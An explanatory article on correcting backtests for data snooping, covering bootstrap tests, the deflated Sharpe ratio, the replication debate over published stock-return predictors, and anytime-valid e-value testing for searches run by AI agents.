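Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, published in 2005, modifies the Reality Check by dividing each strategy's average by its standard error, so volatile strategies no longer dominate. It also skips the subtraction in step 4 for any strategy whose t-statistic is below −√(2 ln ln n). With 240 months this limit is −1.84, or an annual Sharpe ratio of about −0.41. The 40 bad settings have t-statistics of around −4.5, so their averages stay far below zero in the artificial histories and almost never produce the largest result. The p-value returns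 to about 0.07. Like the Reality Check, Hansen's test preserves the overlap between strategies.

### Finding more than one good strategy

White and Hansen test only whether the best strategy beats the benchmark. Romano and Wolf's method finds as many good strategies as it can while keeping the chance of any false selection at 5%.

1. Divide each strategy's average advantage over the benchmark by its standard error.
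2. Use the bootstrap, as in the Reality Check, to find the value that the luckiest strategy exceeds only 5% of the time.
3. Select every strategy above this threshold. If there are none, stop.
4. Remove the selected strategies, calculate a new threshold for the rest and return to step 3.

The threshold falls as the list gets shorter. With 20 independent strategies, it starts at 2.80 and drops to about 2.7 after five selections. The method improves on the Reality Check in the same way that Holm's method improves on Bonferroni's. Romano and Wolf proved that in large samples it keeps the error rate at or below 5% even when some of the strategies are good. White had proved this only for searches in which none are good.

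Bootstrap tests can still select useless strategies when the market falls. Anghel, in *When Multiple Testing Procedures Fail Under Extreme Data Snooping Pressure?*, tested them on a very large set of trading rules based on past prices, with holding the market as the benchmark. A rule that is sometimes out of the market tends to beat that benchmark when prices fall. In a period when the market fell 20% a year, a rule that held it on a random half of days would have beaten the benchmark by about 10 percentage points a year on average, before costs.

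Including every rule in the test removed the false findings that came from lucky forecasts, but not those caused by a tendency to stay out of a falling market. In simulations of falling markets, keeping the error rate at 5% required an average t-statistic of 3.85, about twice the figure for rising markets. Anghel found the same pattern in stocks, currencies and cryptocurrencies. A researcher could also compare each rule with one that stays out of the market equally often but on random days.

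### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio needs only the winning strategy's returns and a description of the search. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado published it in 2014. It builds on the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, describe as the probability that an estimated Sharpe ratio exceeds a given threshold when returns don't follow a bell curve. The deflated version uses the best result expected from useless trials as the threshold:

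DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) )

SR is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of periods and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below x. The skewness g₃ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis g₄ is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme returns are more common. SR₀ is the expected highest t among N useless trials, from the formula in the previous section, multiplied by √V, where V is the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios. Researchers usually require a DSR of at least 0.95.

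In the running example, SR is 0.60/√12, or 0.173 a month, and SR₀ is about 0.123. If returns follow a bell curve, the DSR is 0.78, so the strategy fails. With a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 7, which would be rather extreme for monthly returns, the DSR is 0.76.

A worthless search has a 7% chance of doing as well as the example, not the 22% that a DSR of 0.78 seems to imply. The two differ because the formula treats SR₀ as a fixed target and allows for the standard error of a single Sharpe ratio, which is 0.22 a year. The best of 20 useless settings varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.12. To reach a DSR of 0.95, the example would need a Sharpe ratio of about 0.80, which fewer than 1 in 250 worthless searches would achieve. For independent trials, the 0.95 rule is therefore much stricter than a 5% test.

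The result also depends on how the researcher estimates V. The original method uses the spread of the trials' observed Sharpe ratios. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* uses a theoretical value because most of its logged trials measured something other than a Sharpe ratio. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) applies the DSR to the best of 901 rules for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. That rule had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a DSR of 0.423, slightly below the 0.5 it would get if its Sharpe ratio only matched the best expected from rules with no skill.

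Even that score depends on V being small. The best of 901 independent useless strategies would have an average t-statistic of about 3.2, and a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 would need about 130 years of data to reach that. The score was probably higher than this implies because the 901 rules were variations on one idea and had similar Sharpe ratios.

A researcher can easily correct twice for overlap between trials. *QuantCortex* (2026), on auditing backtests, describes the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) as using the effective number of trials and the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios (V). This works if the trials form groups of near-copies. But if every pair of the 20 settings has a correlation of 0.5, that correlation already brings their Sharpe ratios closer together and lowers V. Replacing 20 with an effective number of six or seven would correct for it again, lowering the expected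 best Sharpe ratio to about 0.2 a year, when the correct figure is 0.30.

The formula also assumes that each period's return is independent of the last. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a new variance for the Sharpe ratio when calm and turbulent periods cluster. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) proposes a new standard for reporting the ratio. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by the same three, criticises researchers for ignoring a test's power and for treating a p-value as the probability that a strategy works.

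### How long a backtest must be

The minimum backtest length is the number of years at which the best of N useless strategies would be expected to have a given annual Sharpe ratio:

minimum years = (expected highest t among N trials / annual Sharpe ratio)²

| Independent trials | Years for a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 | Years for 1.0 | Years for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 14.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
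| 100 | 25.6 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 42.4 | 10.6 | 2.6 |

The running example needs at least (1.90/0.60)², or about ten, years of data and has 20. It still fails the 5% test, because the minimum is only the length at which the best result from a search over worthless strategies typically matches the reported strategy. Backtests shorter than the minimum are weak evidence, and longer ones can be too.

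The minimum track record length, by contrast, is the time a single strategy needs for its Sharpe ratio to be significantly above zero. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) notes that it doesn't depend on the number of trials. The example needs about 93 months, so its 240 months look ample by this measure.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Jonathan Borwein, López de Prado and Qiji Zhu proposed another measure, which checks whether the winner of a search on one part of the data also does well on the rest. In the running example, a researcher would calculate it as follows:

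1. Put the monthly returns of all 20 settings in a table, with one column for each setting, and cut the 240 months into 16 blocks of 15.
2. Choose eight blocks and find the setting with the highest Sharpe ratio in them.
3. Rank that setting among all 20 in the other eight blocks.
4. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share in which the winner ranks in the bottom half of the settings.

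If the settings are independent and useless, the average is about 50%. The method needs the returns of every setting tried, but it makes no assumption about how they overlap. It does assume the order of the blocks doesn't matter, because many of the splits choose a winner on later data and test it on earlier data.

The measure assesses the choice between settings, not their profits. If 19 settings steadily lost 5% a year and one steadily lost 1%, the same setting would win every time and the probability would be close to zero. If all 20 were profitable and nearly identical, the choice between them would depend on luck and the probability would be near 50%.

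### False positives and missed discoveries

A stricter test allows fewer false positives but misses more strategies that work. The table compares three rules for 20 independent settings and 20 years of data. The last two columns give the chance that a setting with the stated true Sharpe ratio passes.

| Rule | Sharpe ratio needed | Chance that any of 20 useless settings passes | True ratio of 0.5 | True ratio of 0.8 |
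|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided 5% test, no correction | 0.37 | 64% | 72% | 97% |
| Bonferroni | 0.63 | 5% | 28% | 78% |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.4% | 9% | 50% |

Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, measured the same trade-off by planting real signals in simulated data. In the main experiment, 5 of 40 strategies had a true advantage. One rule selected the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio over 322 days. The other selected the best strategy that passed four checks, including a DSR of at least 0.95, or nothing if none passed. Zheng ran each case 400 times.

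| Typical t-statistic of the real signals | Share of simple choices that were false | How often the checked rule chose anything | Share of its choices that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.87 | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Zheng concludes that the checks are useful when signals are weak and only add work when the typical t-statistic is above about 2.5. The evidence for the first claim is thin, because the checked rule chose a strategy in only about 7 of 400 runs with the weakest signals and about 19 with the next weakest. The second claim depends on the design, in which 5 of the 40 strategies always worked. If none had worked, the simple rule would have been wrong every time, and a researcher can't know beforehand whether any strategy works.

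A second experiment, using strategies whose returns had correlations of about 0.89, had similar results. It also showed that Zheng had made a serious mistake by calculating the DSR from total returns. The simulated market's daily volatility was 2.08%, compared with 0.7% for the part of the return specific to each strategy, so market movements hid the signal and the check rejected every real strategy, even those with a t-statistic of 4.0. A user who saw only these rejections could easily have blamed the strategies. After Zheng subtracted the market's return, the checked rule found a real strategy in 98% of runs at a t-statistic of 4.0.

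Combining several measures doesn't guarantee a useful result either. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* describes the MinervaScore, a grade that combines the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability of backtest overfitting, Hansen's test and the minimum track record length. Zheng reports that its developers calibrated it on 359,062 backtests, but that its rank correlation with performance on later market data was 0.013 (p = 0.40). The grade may still have identified overfitted backtests correctly if few of the strategies had any real advantage to rank.

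### When nobody counted the trials

All of these corrections require a record of the search. Bonferroni and the deflated Sharpe ratio need the number of trials, while the bootstrap tests and the probability of backtest overfitting need the returns of every strategy tried. Nikolopoulos argues that in machine learning the number of trials is often implicit or effectively infinite, because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. *QuantCortex* had an incomplete trial history, so it reports performance and margins of error only for the strategies in the study.

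Even a carefully documented search can be hard to count. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) lists a grid of 2,916 possible settings and five random seeds, the starting points for a model's random choices. It calculates the deflated Sharpe ratio using a count of 14,580, which is the number of possible combinations rather than the number of runs. Counting the seeds raises the expected highest t from 3.55 to 3.95, although runs that differ only in their seed probably overlap heavily.

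The most reliable solution is to have the software count the strategies tried, so that the count doesn't depend on anyone's memory. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) uses a ledger that records every distinct strategy the search evaluated, including each intermediate refinement. The ledger leaves out strategies that the researchers deliberately gave future information, because their very high Sharpe ratios would inflate V.

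With White's test, such a record can be compact. After each new model, the researcher only has to update V and the largest result in each artificial history. With 1,000 histories, the record contains 1,001 numbers, however many models have been tried. A colleague who has these numbers, the benchmark and the settings of the random number generator can continue the search without knowing which models have already failed.

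If no record of the trials exists, a reader can work out how many would make the result insignificant. In the running example, the corrected p-value reaches 5% at 14 independent trials, so anyone who suspects there were more should dismiss the result. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.80, it would take about 300 trials. The reader then has to judge whether the researcher could plausibly have tried that many.

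Rerunning the pipeline on noise makes it unnecessary to count trials, provided the search is automated. This is most useful for tuning searches like Nikolopoulos's, which covered 400 XGBoost settings but had an estimated number of trials that was far too low.

Noise runs can't reproduce the choices a researcher made before writing the final code. Suppose the researcher in the example had already tried four other versions of the pipeline, each with 20 settings, and deleted them because the results were poor. Noise runs of the surviving version would still give p = 0.07, but the correct figure for all 100 independent settings is 0.31. The deleted versions could be rerun on noise only if someone still had the code. Even then, the correction could be incomplete, because the researcher chose each new version after seeing how the last one did on real data and might have chosen differently after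 seeing results from noise.

Automated controls can also leave out an early selection step. Gafarov (2026), in *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pump.fun Meme Coins*, tested whether traders could have profited by copying groups of accounts that launched cryptocurrency tokens. Gafarov identified the groups from payments between accounts, ranked them with hindsight and compared the best with random controls. The controls repeated the ranking but not the search for groups, so, as Gafarov acknowledges, they don't account for the whole selection procedure. After Holm's correction, 3 of 40 tests were significant, but the correction covers only the 40 tests that Gafarov included.

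## How many published return predictors are spurious?

Since the 1960s researchers have tested ideas on the same US stock returns, and journals have mostly printed the ones that worked, leaving no record of the full search. Estimates of the share of published predictors that are spurious run from under 10% to over half. Much of the gap depends on whether a study counts a predictor as spurious only if it has no effect or whenever it fails a strict test, and on how much the tests rely on very small companies. Probably only a minority of published predictors have no effect, but the typical effect is smaller than the published one, and among large stocks it is often too small to matter.

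### The case for a higher threshold

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, collected 316 factors from 313 papers. A factor here is any variable that might explain why some stocks earn more than others, from company size to political donations. The number discovered rose from about one a year in the 1980s to about 18 a year in the decade to 2012. Almost all the published t-statistics were above 1.96.

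Harvey and colleagues treated this literature as one large search and applied the usual multiple-testing corrections. They also estimated that 71% of the factors researchers had tried were never published, and recalculated the significance thresholds to account for them.

| Correction | t needed if every test was published | t needed allowing for unpublished tests | Factors that fail, out of 296 with significant results |
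|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 5% chance of any false finding | 3.78 | 4.01 | 158 |
| Holm, 5% chance of any false finding | 3.64 | 3.96 | 142 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 1% false discovery rate | 3.39 | 3.68 | 132 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 5% false discovery rate | 2.78 | 3.18 | 80 |

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) proposed that a new factor should have a t-statistic above 3.0, and concluded that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false". They would accept a lower bar for a factor derived from economic theory, because theory leaves less room for data mining, but they consider 2.0 too low for any factor. The strategy in the running example has a t-statistic of 2.7, so it would fail the 3.0 test. To reach 3.0 over 20 years, it would need a Sharpe ratio of 0.67.

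Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, rebuilt 452 anomalies, which are patterns in returns that standard theory doesn't explain. To limit the influence of microcaps, the smallest listed companies, they weighted each stock by its company's market value and sorted stocks into groups using cutoffs from the New York Stock Exchange, where companies tend to be larger. They found that 65% of the anomalies had a t-statistic below 1.96 and 82% had one below 2.78. Among anomalies related to trading frictions, such as the difficulty of buying and selling a stock, 96% had a t-statistic below 1.96.

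Both studies started from published predictors. Chordia, Goyal and Saretto (2020), in *Anomalies and False Rejections*, instead generated over two million strategies by computer, so their sample also includes strategies that failed. An earlier draft, *Anomalies and Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2018), describes the method. They take the items in company accounts and compute their growth rates, their ratios and every combination of the form (x₁ − x₂)/x₃. For each signal, they form a long-short portfolio and measure its alpha against six known factors. Because the portfolio uses only the top and bottom tenths of stocks, they also run a regression to test whether the signal predicts returns across all the stocks in the sample.

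Chordia and colleagues combined these results with what is known about published strategies to estimate which strategies researchers could have tried. They set the thresholds at 3.8 for alphas and 3.4 for the regressions. They also estimated that about 45% of the findings researchers would accept at the conventional threshold are false.

### The case that most findings hold up

*Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) starts from Hou and colleagues' result and changes the method one step at a time. Its own data cover 153 factors in 93 countries.

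| Step | Share of factors that are significant |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' result | 35% |
| Longer sample, 15 more factors and different portfolios | 55.6% |
| Leave out factors that weren't significant in the original studies | 61.3% |
| Use alpha against the market instead of the raw return | 82.4% |
| Add a Benjamini–Yekutieli correction | 75.6% |
| Replace that correction with a Bayesian model | 82.4% |
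| Apply the model to global data | 82.4% |

The different portfolios compare the top and bottom thirds of stocks instead of the top and bottom tenths, and they cap the weight of the largest companies. These choices are defensible, but together with the longer sample and extra factors they raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. A large share of published factors must therefore be so close to the threshold that reasonable choices determine whether they pass.

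Switching from raw returns to alpha matters about as much. Suppose a strategy buys stocks that move half as much as the market and shorts stocks that move one and a half times as much. When the market earns 6% a year, this exposure costs the strategy 6%. If its raw return were zero, its alpha would be 6%, but Hou and colleagues' test would count it as a failure. A strategy can also have a significant raw return but no significant alpha. In a 2017 draft covering 447 anomalies, Hou and colleagues found 161 with significant raw returns, and 115 of those had no significant alpha against their own model, which includes several factors besides the market.

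The Bayesian model assumes that a factor's alpha is zero on average, which pulls every estimate towards zero. It also pools evidence across related factors, so if ten ways of measuring cheapness have all worked in many countries, each becomes more believable. The two effects cancelled out in this sample. The model estimates a false discovery rate of 0.1%, and allowing for publication bias lowers the share of significant US factors only to 81.5%, or 79.8% under stricter assumptions. The paper discloses that Kelly and Pedersen both work for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar strategies.

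Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, and Tom Zimmermann rebuilt the strategies using the original papers' methods. In *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022), they report that the t-statistics from their rebuilt strategies match the original ones on average. They also say that the original papers had clearly shown significant returns for only about 26% of the strategies Hou and colleagues tested, so many of the strategies counted as failed replications had not been clearly significant originally. Jensen and colleagues made a much smaller adjustment for the same problem, removing 34 factors.

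Luck can't easily produce the large t-statistics in their database. Of its 207 predictors, 121 have a t-statistic of at least 3 and 74 of at least 4. A useless predictor reaches 4, in either direction, about once in 16,000 attempts, so getting 74 such results by luck would take about 1.2 million independent attempts.

Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, calculates an upper limit on the share of false findings.

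1. The earlier formula for the share of findings that are false divides 5% times the share of useless ideas by the share of all ideas that reach significance, here a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction.
2. Nobody observes the failed ideas, so Chen uses a pessimistic substitute: 29,000 strategies that a computer built from accounting ratios without any theory. About 33% of them have t-statistics beyond 2. If researchers do at least as well as the computer, the false share is at most 5%/33%, or 15%.
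3. This still assumes that every idea is useless. Useless strategies should have t-statistics between −0.5 and 0.5 about 38% of the time, but only 21.5% of the computer's strategies do. At most 21.5/38.3, or 56%, of them can be useless.
4. Multiplying 15% by 0.56 gives a limit of about 9%.

Chen drew similar conclusions from the average published t-statistic. Hand-collected figures from the original papers give a limit of 10% to 12% on the share of predictors that are spurious. A set of replications that includes later data has an average t-statistic of 3.1 and gives a limit of 32%.

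### What counts as false

Harvey and colleagues' "most" refers to the 158 of 296 factors (53%) that failed the Bonferroni correction. That correction is so strict that failing it doesn't show a factor is useless. Eighty factors (27%) failed the most lenient test in their table.

Their paper also estimates how many factors are useless. They modelled the literature as a mixture of factors that earn nothing and factors that earn something. In their preferred version, researchers tried 1,378 factors and 44% of them, or about 612, were useless. About 5% of the useless factors, or 31, would look significant by chance. The model has 353 significant factors in all, so about 9% of those are false, as Chen points out.

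This agreement is weaker than it looks because the model depends on an assumption about how many tests went unpublished, which nobody can observe. The preferred version assumes that half of the factors with t-statistics between 1.96 and 2.57 went unpublished. When Harvey and colleagues assumed two-thirds instead, the model had 2,696 factors, 72% of them useless, and about 97 of roughly 411 significant findings were false. That is 24%, nearly triple the estimate from the preferred version.

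True factors aren't necessarily large, either. In the preferred version, the average true factor earns 0.55% a month and has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.44, and about 70% of true factors have a ratio below 0.5. Harvey and colleagues thought the number of true factors in their model seemed high, but suggested that statistics alone couldn't reduce it much further.

A threshold of 3.0 therefore discards many real effects. Chen and Zimmermann simulated the same model and found that 81% of the factors with t-statistics between 1.96 and 3.0 were real, with true returns averaging 1.6 standard errors. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how harmful missed discoveries are compared with false ones. In *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (2020), Harvey and Liu propose setting the threshold by the acceptable ratio of missed discoveries to false ones. They also find that existing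 methods lack the power to detect fund managers who outperform.

### Very small stocks and the base rate

Chen's 9% applies to equal-weighted portfolios, which invest as much in the smallest company as in the largest. When he weighted the stocks in the 29,000 computer-generated strategies by company value, only 10.7% of the strategies had t-statistics beyond 2, and the upper limit on the false share rose to 41%. The limit is 22% when alpha is measured against the market, and 31% when size, value and momentum factors are also included. All of these limits are below half, but they are too high to rule out a large number of false findings.

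The same figures affect how far to trust a particular result. Chen and Zimmermann treat an observed t-statistic as the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If true effects across all ideas follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of σ, the best estimate of the true effect is

observed t × σ² / (1 + σ²)

For published predictors they estimate σ at about 3, so the formula keeps 90% of the observed value. The estimate assumes that published and abandoned factors come from a single bell curve. The table applies the formula to the running example's Sharpe ratio of 0.60, as if its settings had come from each of four groups of ideas in turn. For the computer-generated strategies, the values of σ were chosen to match the share with t-statistics beyond 2.

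| Where the idea comes from | Share with t beyond 2 | σ | Share of the result to keep | Sharpe ratio of 0.60 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' ideas, as estimated from published predictors | 53% | 3.0 | 90% | 0.54 |
| Computer-built strategies, equal-weighted | 32.5% | 1.8 | 76% | 0.46 |
| Computer-built strategies, value-weighted, alpha against the market | 17.1% | 1.1 | 53% | 0.32 |
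| Computer-built strategies, value-weighted | 10.7% | 0.7 | 35% | 0.21 |

The t-statistic is 2.7 in every row, and only the base rate differs. Real effects probably include more extreme values than a bell curve would predict, in which case very large t-statistics need less shrinking than this.

The base rate may also change over time. Chinco, Neuhierl and Weber (2019), in *Estimating The Anomaly Baserate*, estimated it from 83 known predictors between 1973 and 2015. They fitted ridge regressions and found the penalty that worked best. Heavier penalties work best when true effects are small, so they could use the best penalty to estimate the standard deviation of the true effects. If it is 1% a month, a new predictor has a 32% chance of earning or losing more than 1% a month. If it is 2%, the chance is 62%.

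They found that the chance of discovering a tradable predictor was much higher in 2003 than in 1990. A strategy that held every known predictor with a forecast return above 1% a month had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 0.22. Adjusting the forecasts for the current base rate raised it to 0.50. A single threshold for all periods would not account for changes in the base rate.

### Returns after the original sample

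Tests on later data avoid the argument over thresholds. McLean and Pontiff (2016) rebuilt 97 published predictors and tracked them past the end of the original samples. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original sample and publication than they had been in the sample. After publication they were 58% lower, according to Jensen and colleagues.

Luck that raised a predictor's return in the original sample should not persist after that sample ends, and most investors learn of the predictor only when the paper appears. The 26% decline before publication is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of the original return due to luck, and much of the further decline after publication may come from investors trading on the research. Chen and Zimmermann found the same 26% decline in their database over the first three years after each sample.

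The limit is imprecise because the periods between sample and publication are only about four years long. The standard error is around 10 percentage points, so Chen and Zimmermann say that luck could account for between none and 46% of the published return. McLean and Pontiff also dropped 12 of the 97 predictors because they couldn't reproduce the original results. Harvey and colleagues argue that those 12 should count as 100% declines. If each predictor has equal weight, this would raise the average decline from 26% to about 35%.

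We also can't tell from an average decline which predictors are false. A 26% decline in returns could mean that about a quarter of the predictors were pure luck and the rest held up perfectly, or that every predictor was real but overstated. An investor choosing a few predictors would face very different risks in the two cases.

Luck is also hard to separate from changes in the market. Returns far from the original sample, including the years before it, are about 50% lower. Investors trading on a published paper can't have caused the lower returns in those earlier years. Linnainmaa and Roberts (2018) concluded that most accounting-based anomalies are probably products of data mining. Chen and Zimmermann reply that the effect of luck should disappear immediately outside the sample, so a decline that grows with distance from the sample must reflect real changes in expected returns.

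International data don't settle this. Jacobs and Müller (2020) found that the United States is the only country where anomaly returns reliably decline after publication. Investors may trade away anomalies mainly in the United States, but the decline could also reflect selection. Researchers found most of these predictors in US data, so chance would have inflated the original US returns more than those elsewhere, and they would fall further after publication even if nobody traded on them.

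Jensen and colleagues expect alphas to decline somewhat after the original sample, because someone who starts out sceptical should believe only part of a good result. They found that factors with higher alphas in the original sample generally had higher alphas afterwards, which wouldn't happen if the original results were all luck. The decline was somewhat larger than their model predicted, which they say could be due to either arbitrage or data mining.

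### Predictors chosen without hindsight

The test mentioned earlier, which gave models more than 18,000 financial statement signals to avoid hindsight, comes from Li, Yan and colleagues' *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2023). They trained boosted regression trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, on those signals and tested the forecasts on returns from 1987 to 2019. They then repeated this with published predictors and the same kind of model.

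| Signals | Average long-short return per month, equal-weighted | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| More than 18,000 financial statement signals | 0.95% | 1.02 |
| Predictors from Gu and colleagues' study | 3.57% | 2.35 to 2.95 |
| Predictors from Chen and Zimmermann's database | 5.18% | 3.68 |

The range in the second row covers neural networks as well as trees. The gap between the rows is too large for the software to explain, but it overstates the effect of hindsight. The published lists include signals that aren't in financial statements, such as last month's return, which tends to reverse. Removing that signal lowered the 3.57% to 3.04%. Researchers may also have chosen their predictors for good economic reasons that an investor at the time could have worked out.

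The 0.95% monthly return, which has a t-statistic of 6.63, is evidence that accounting data contain real information about returns, because the model chose its signals using only earlier data. When larger companies are weighted more heavily, the return drops to 0.40% a month, with a t-statistic of 2.34 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.30. This result is borderline, because a Sharpe ratio of 0.30 over 33 years implies a t-statistic of only 1.7 by the square-root rule. Among large stocks, the returns were at best marginally significant.

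Trading costs reduced the monthly returns to 0.73% equal-weighted and 0.25% value-weighted. A similar model that used only past returns lost money after costs with either weighting. Chen cites other work that found published strategies haven't been profitable in recent years after bid-ask spreads.

### Sunspots and the weather

Most of this evidence is about which stocks will do better than others. Some researchers also try to forecast when an anomaly will earn high returns, for instance by regressing its monthly returns on a measure of investor sentiment. In *Predicting Anomaly Performance with Politics, the Weather, Global Warming, Sunspots, and the Stars* (2014), Novy-Marx ran ordinary regressions of this kind with much less plausible predictors. The weather in Manhattan, global warming, El Niño, sunspots, the positions of the planets and the party of the US president all appeared to predict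 the returns of well-known anomalies.

This kind of regression also produces a low p-value for sunspots, so a low p-value alone can't show that sentiment matters. Sentiment was a more plausible predictor than sunspots before the test, and that prior plausibility is another form of the base rate.

The absurd predictors succeed partly because many of them are persistent. Sunspots, for example, rise and fall over about 11 years. Suppose that sunspots and an anomaly's expected return both have a monthly autocorrelation of 0.99, and that the expected return accounts for 1% of the variation in the anomaly's returns. Under the formula for persistent features, an unrelated series as persistent as sunspots would then look significant about 16% of the time instead of 5%.

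The number of possible pairs adds to the problem. A researcher with 20 irrelevant series and 20 anomalies can run 400 regressions. At a 5% false positive rate, about 20 would be significant, and at 16% about 66 would be. Harvey and colleagues name Novy-Marx's study as an ideal setting for multiple testing methods. Those methods would correct for the number of regressions, but not for standard errors that are too small for slow-moving series.

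Sunspots and temperatures are also useful as noise features, because they have realistic trends and cycles that a researcher would otherwise have to build into simulated data. A researcher who proposes a new variable for timing an anomaly could compare it with a few dozen such series.

Published predictors of the whole stock market's return have a weaker record than stock-picking predictors. Chen and Zimmermann found only two studies that retested these market predictors, and the results often failed to replicate, with many p-values above 0.05. The share that are spurious is probably higher than for stock-picking predictors, but nobody has measured it as carefully.

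## How can a search run by AI agents be tested while it continues?

An AI agent, a program in which a language model decides each step and carries it out, can now search for predictors on its own. It can write a trading rule, backtest it, read the result and write another. In *Propose, Don't Judge*, Qu, Chen and Wang (2026) counted about 25 such systems for finding investment factors in the eighteen months to mid-2026. In every system they examined, the same agent proposed the factors, tested them and chose which to keep.

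Corrections for a fixed list of trials don't fit an open-ended search by AI agents. Bonferroni's threshold depends on the number of trials, and an agent can always add another. Each proposal also depends on earlier results, so an agent tends to submit near-copies of a rule that scored well by chance. Rerunning the agent on noise still works for a search of fixed length, but a search without an end has no final score to compare.

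Checking results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm even with a single strategy. Suppose a researcher tests a useless strategy at the end of every year and stops as soon as the t-statistic passes 1.96 in either direction. Each test has a 5% error rate, but the chance of at least one false alarm within 20 years is about 25%, and it approaches 100% if the researcher keeps testing indefinitely. An agent that checks daily reaches a high error rate much sooner.

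### Evidence as betting wealth

Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate no matter how often someone checks the results. They use e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null.

One way to build an e-value is to bet imaginary money on the strategy:

1. Start with a capital of $1.
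2. Before each day, choose a fraction λ of the capital to bet on the strategy making money that day.
3. After the day, multiply the capital by 1 + λX, where X is the strategy's return, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

If the gambler bets a fraction λ = 0.2 each day and the daily scores X are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4, the capital goes from $1 to $1.10, then $1.03, then $1.12. If the strategy is useless, X averages zero or less given everything known the day before, so the expected capital never rises above $1, whatever fractions the gambler chooses.

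A researcher can stop the test early without invalidating it. Suppose 1,000 gamblers each start with $1, bet on a different useless strategy, and leave if their capital reaches $20. Leaving a fair game early doesn't change what a gambler wins on average, so the group still has at most $1,000 on average, and at most 50 gamblers, on average, can leave with $20. A researcher who declares success when the capital reaches $20 will therefore do so for a useless strategy at most 5% of the time, even after looking every day for decades. Dividing 1 by the highest capital so far gives a p-value that is valid at any moment.

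*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that an anytime-valid test can be equivalent to the sequential probability ratio test without its rule for stopping and accepting the null hypothesis. Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s.

Testing this way takes longer than an ordinary test. With the best possible bet, the logarithm of the capital grows each year by an average of half the squared annual Sharpe ratio. For a strategy with a true ratio of 0.60, that is 0.18 a year, and the capital has an even chance of reaching 20 within about 12.5 years. An ordinary one-sided test on a date fixed in advance has an even chance of significance after 7.5 years. In practice the gambler doesn't know the best bet, so the wait is longer still.

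### A budget for false promotions

Betting allows for repeated looking but doesn't correct for testing many candidates, because with enough gamblers, some will reach $20 by luck. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) makes this distinction for particle physics, where scientists look for a signal at many possible energies.

*Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, presented in November 2026) deals with both problems using a procedure called Promote, which determines when an agent may move a rule from research to trading.

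1. Register the rule before testing it. Freeze its code, settings and cost assumptions, and store a digital fingerprint of them so that any later change is visible.
2. Give the rule a share of a lifetime budget. All the shares ever given out must add up to at most 1.
3. Start the rule's capital at 1 and update it only with returns after registration, net of trading costs. The backtest that led the agent to propose the rule doesn't count.
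4. Promote the rule if its capital reaches 20 divided by its share. With 24 rules and equal shares, the threshold is 480.
5. Start trading in the following period, so that the return that triggered the promotion doesn't count as profit.

A useless rule with a 1/24 share has at most a 1/480 chance of reaching 480, so the chance that any of 24 such rules does is at most 5%, however similar the rules are. The agent can use everything it has seen to choose the next rule and its share, because only later returns count as evidence. Dropping a rule doesn't free its share for reuse, and a changed or revived rule needs a new share.

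The size of the bet affects the result, and choosing it with hindsight would be another search. Benhamou and colleagues therefore split each rule's capital equally between five accounts, which bet 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 35% every day, and use the accounts' combined total.

Two simulations of 3,000 runs each measured false promotions. The first used 24 calendar rules, such as holding shares around the turn of the month, over 2,868 trading days from January 2015 to May 2026. Flipping the sign of all returns at random each day removed any real pattern. In the second, an agent watched 32 streams of random numbers for 768 days and registered whichever had done best recently, about ten per run.

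| Rule for promotion | False promotions, 24 fixed rules | False promotions, rules chosen by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, checked repeatedly, p below 0.05 | 94.5% of runs | 93.1% |
| Capital of 20 for every rule, no shared budget | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| Promote | 0.0% | 1.8% |

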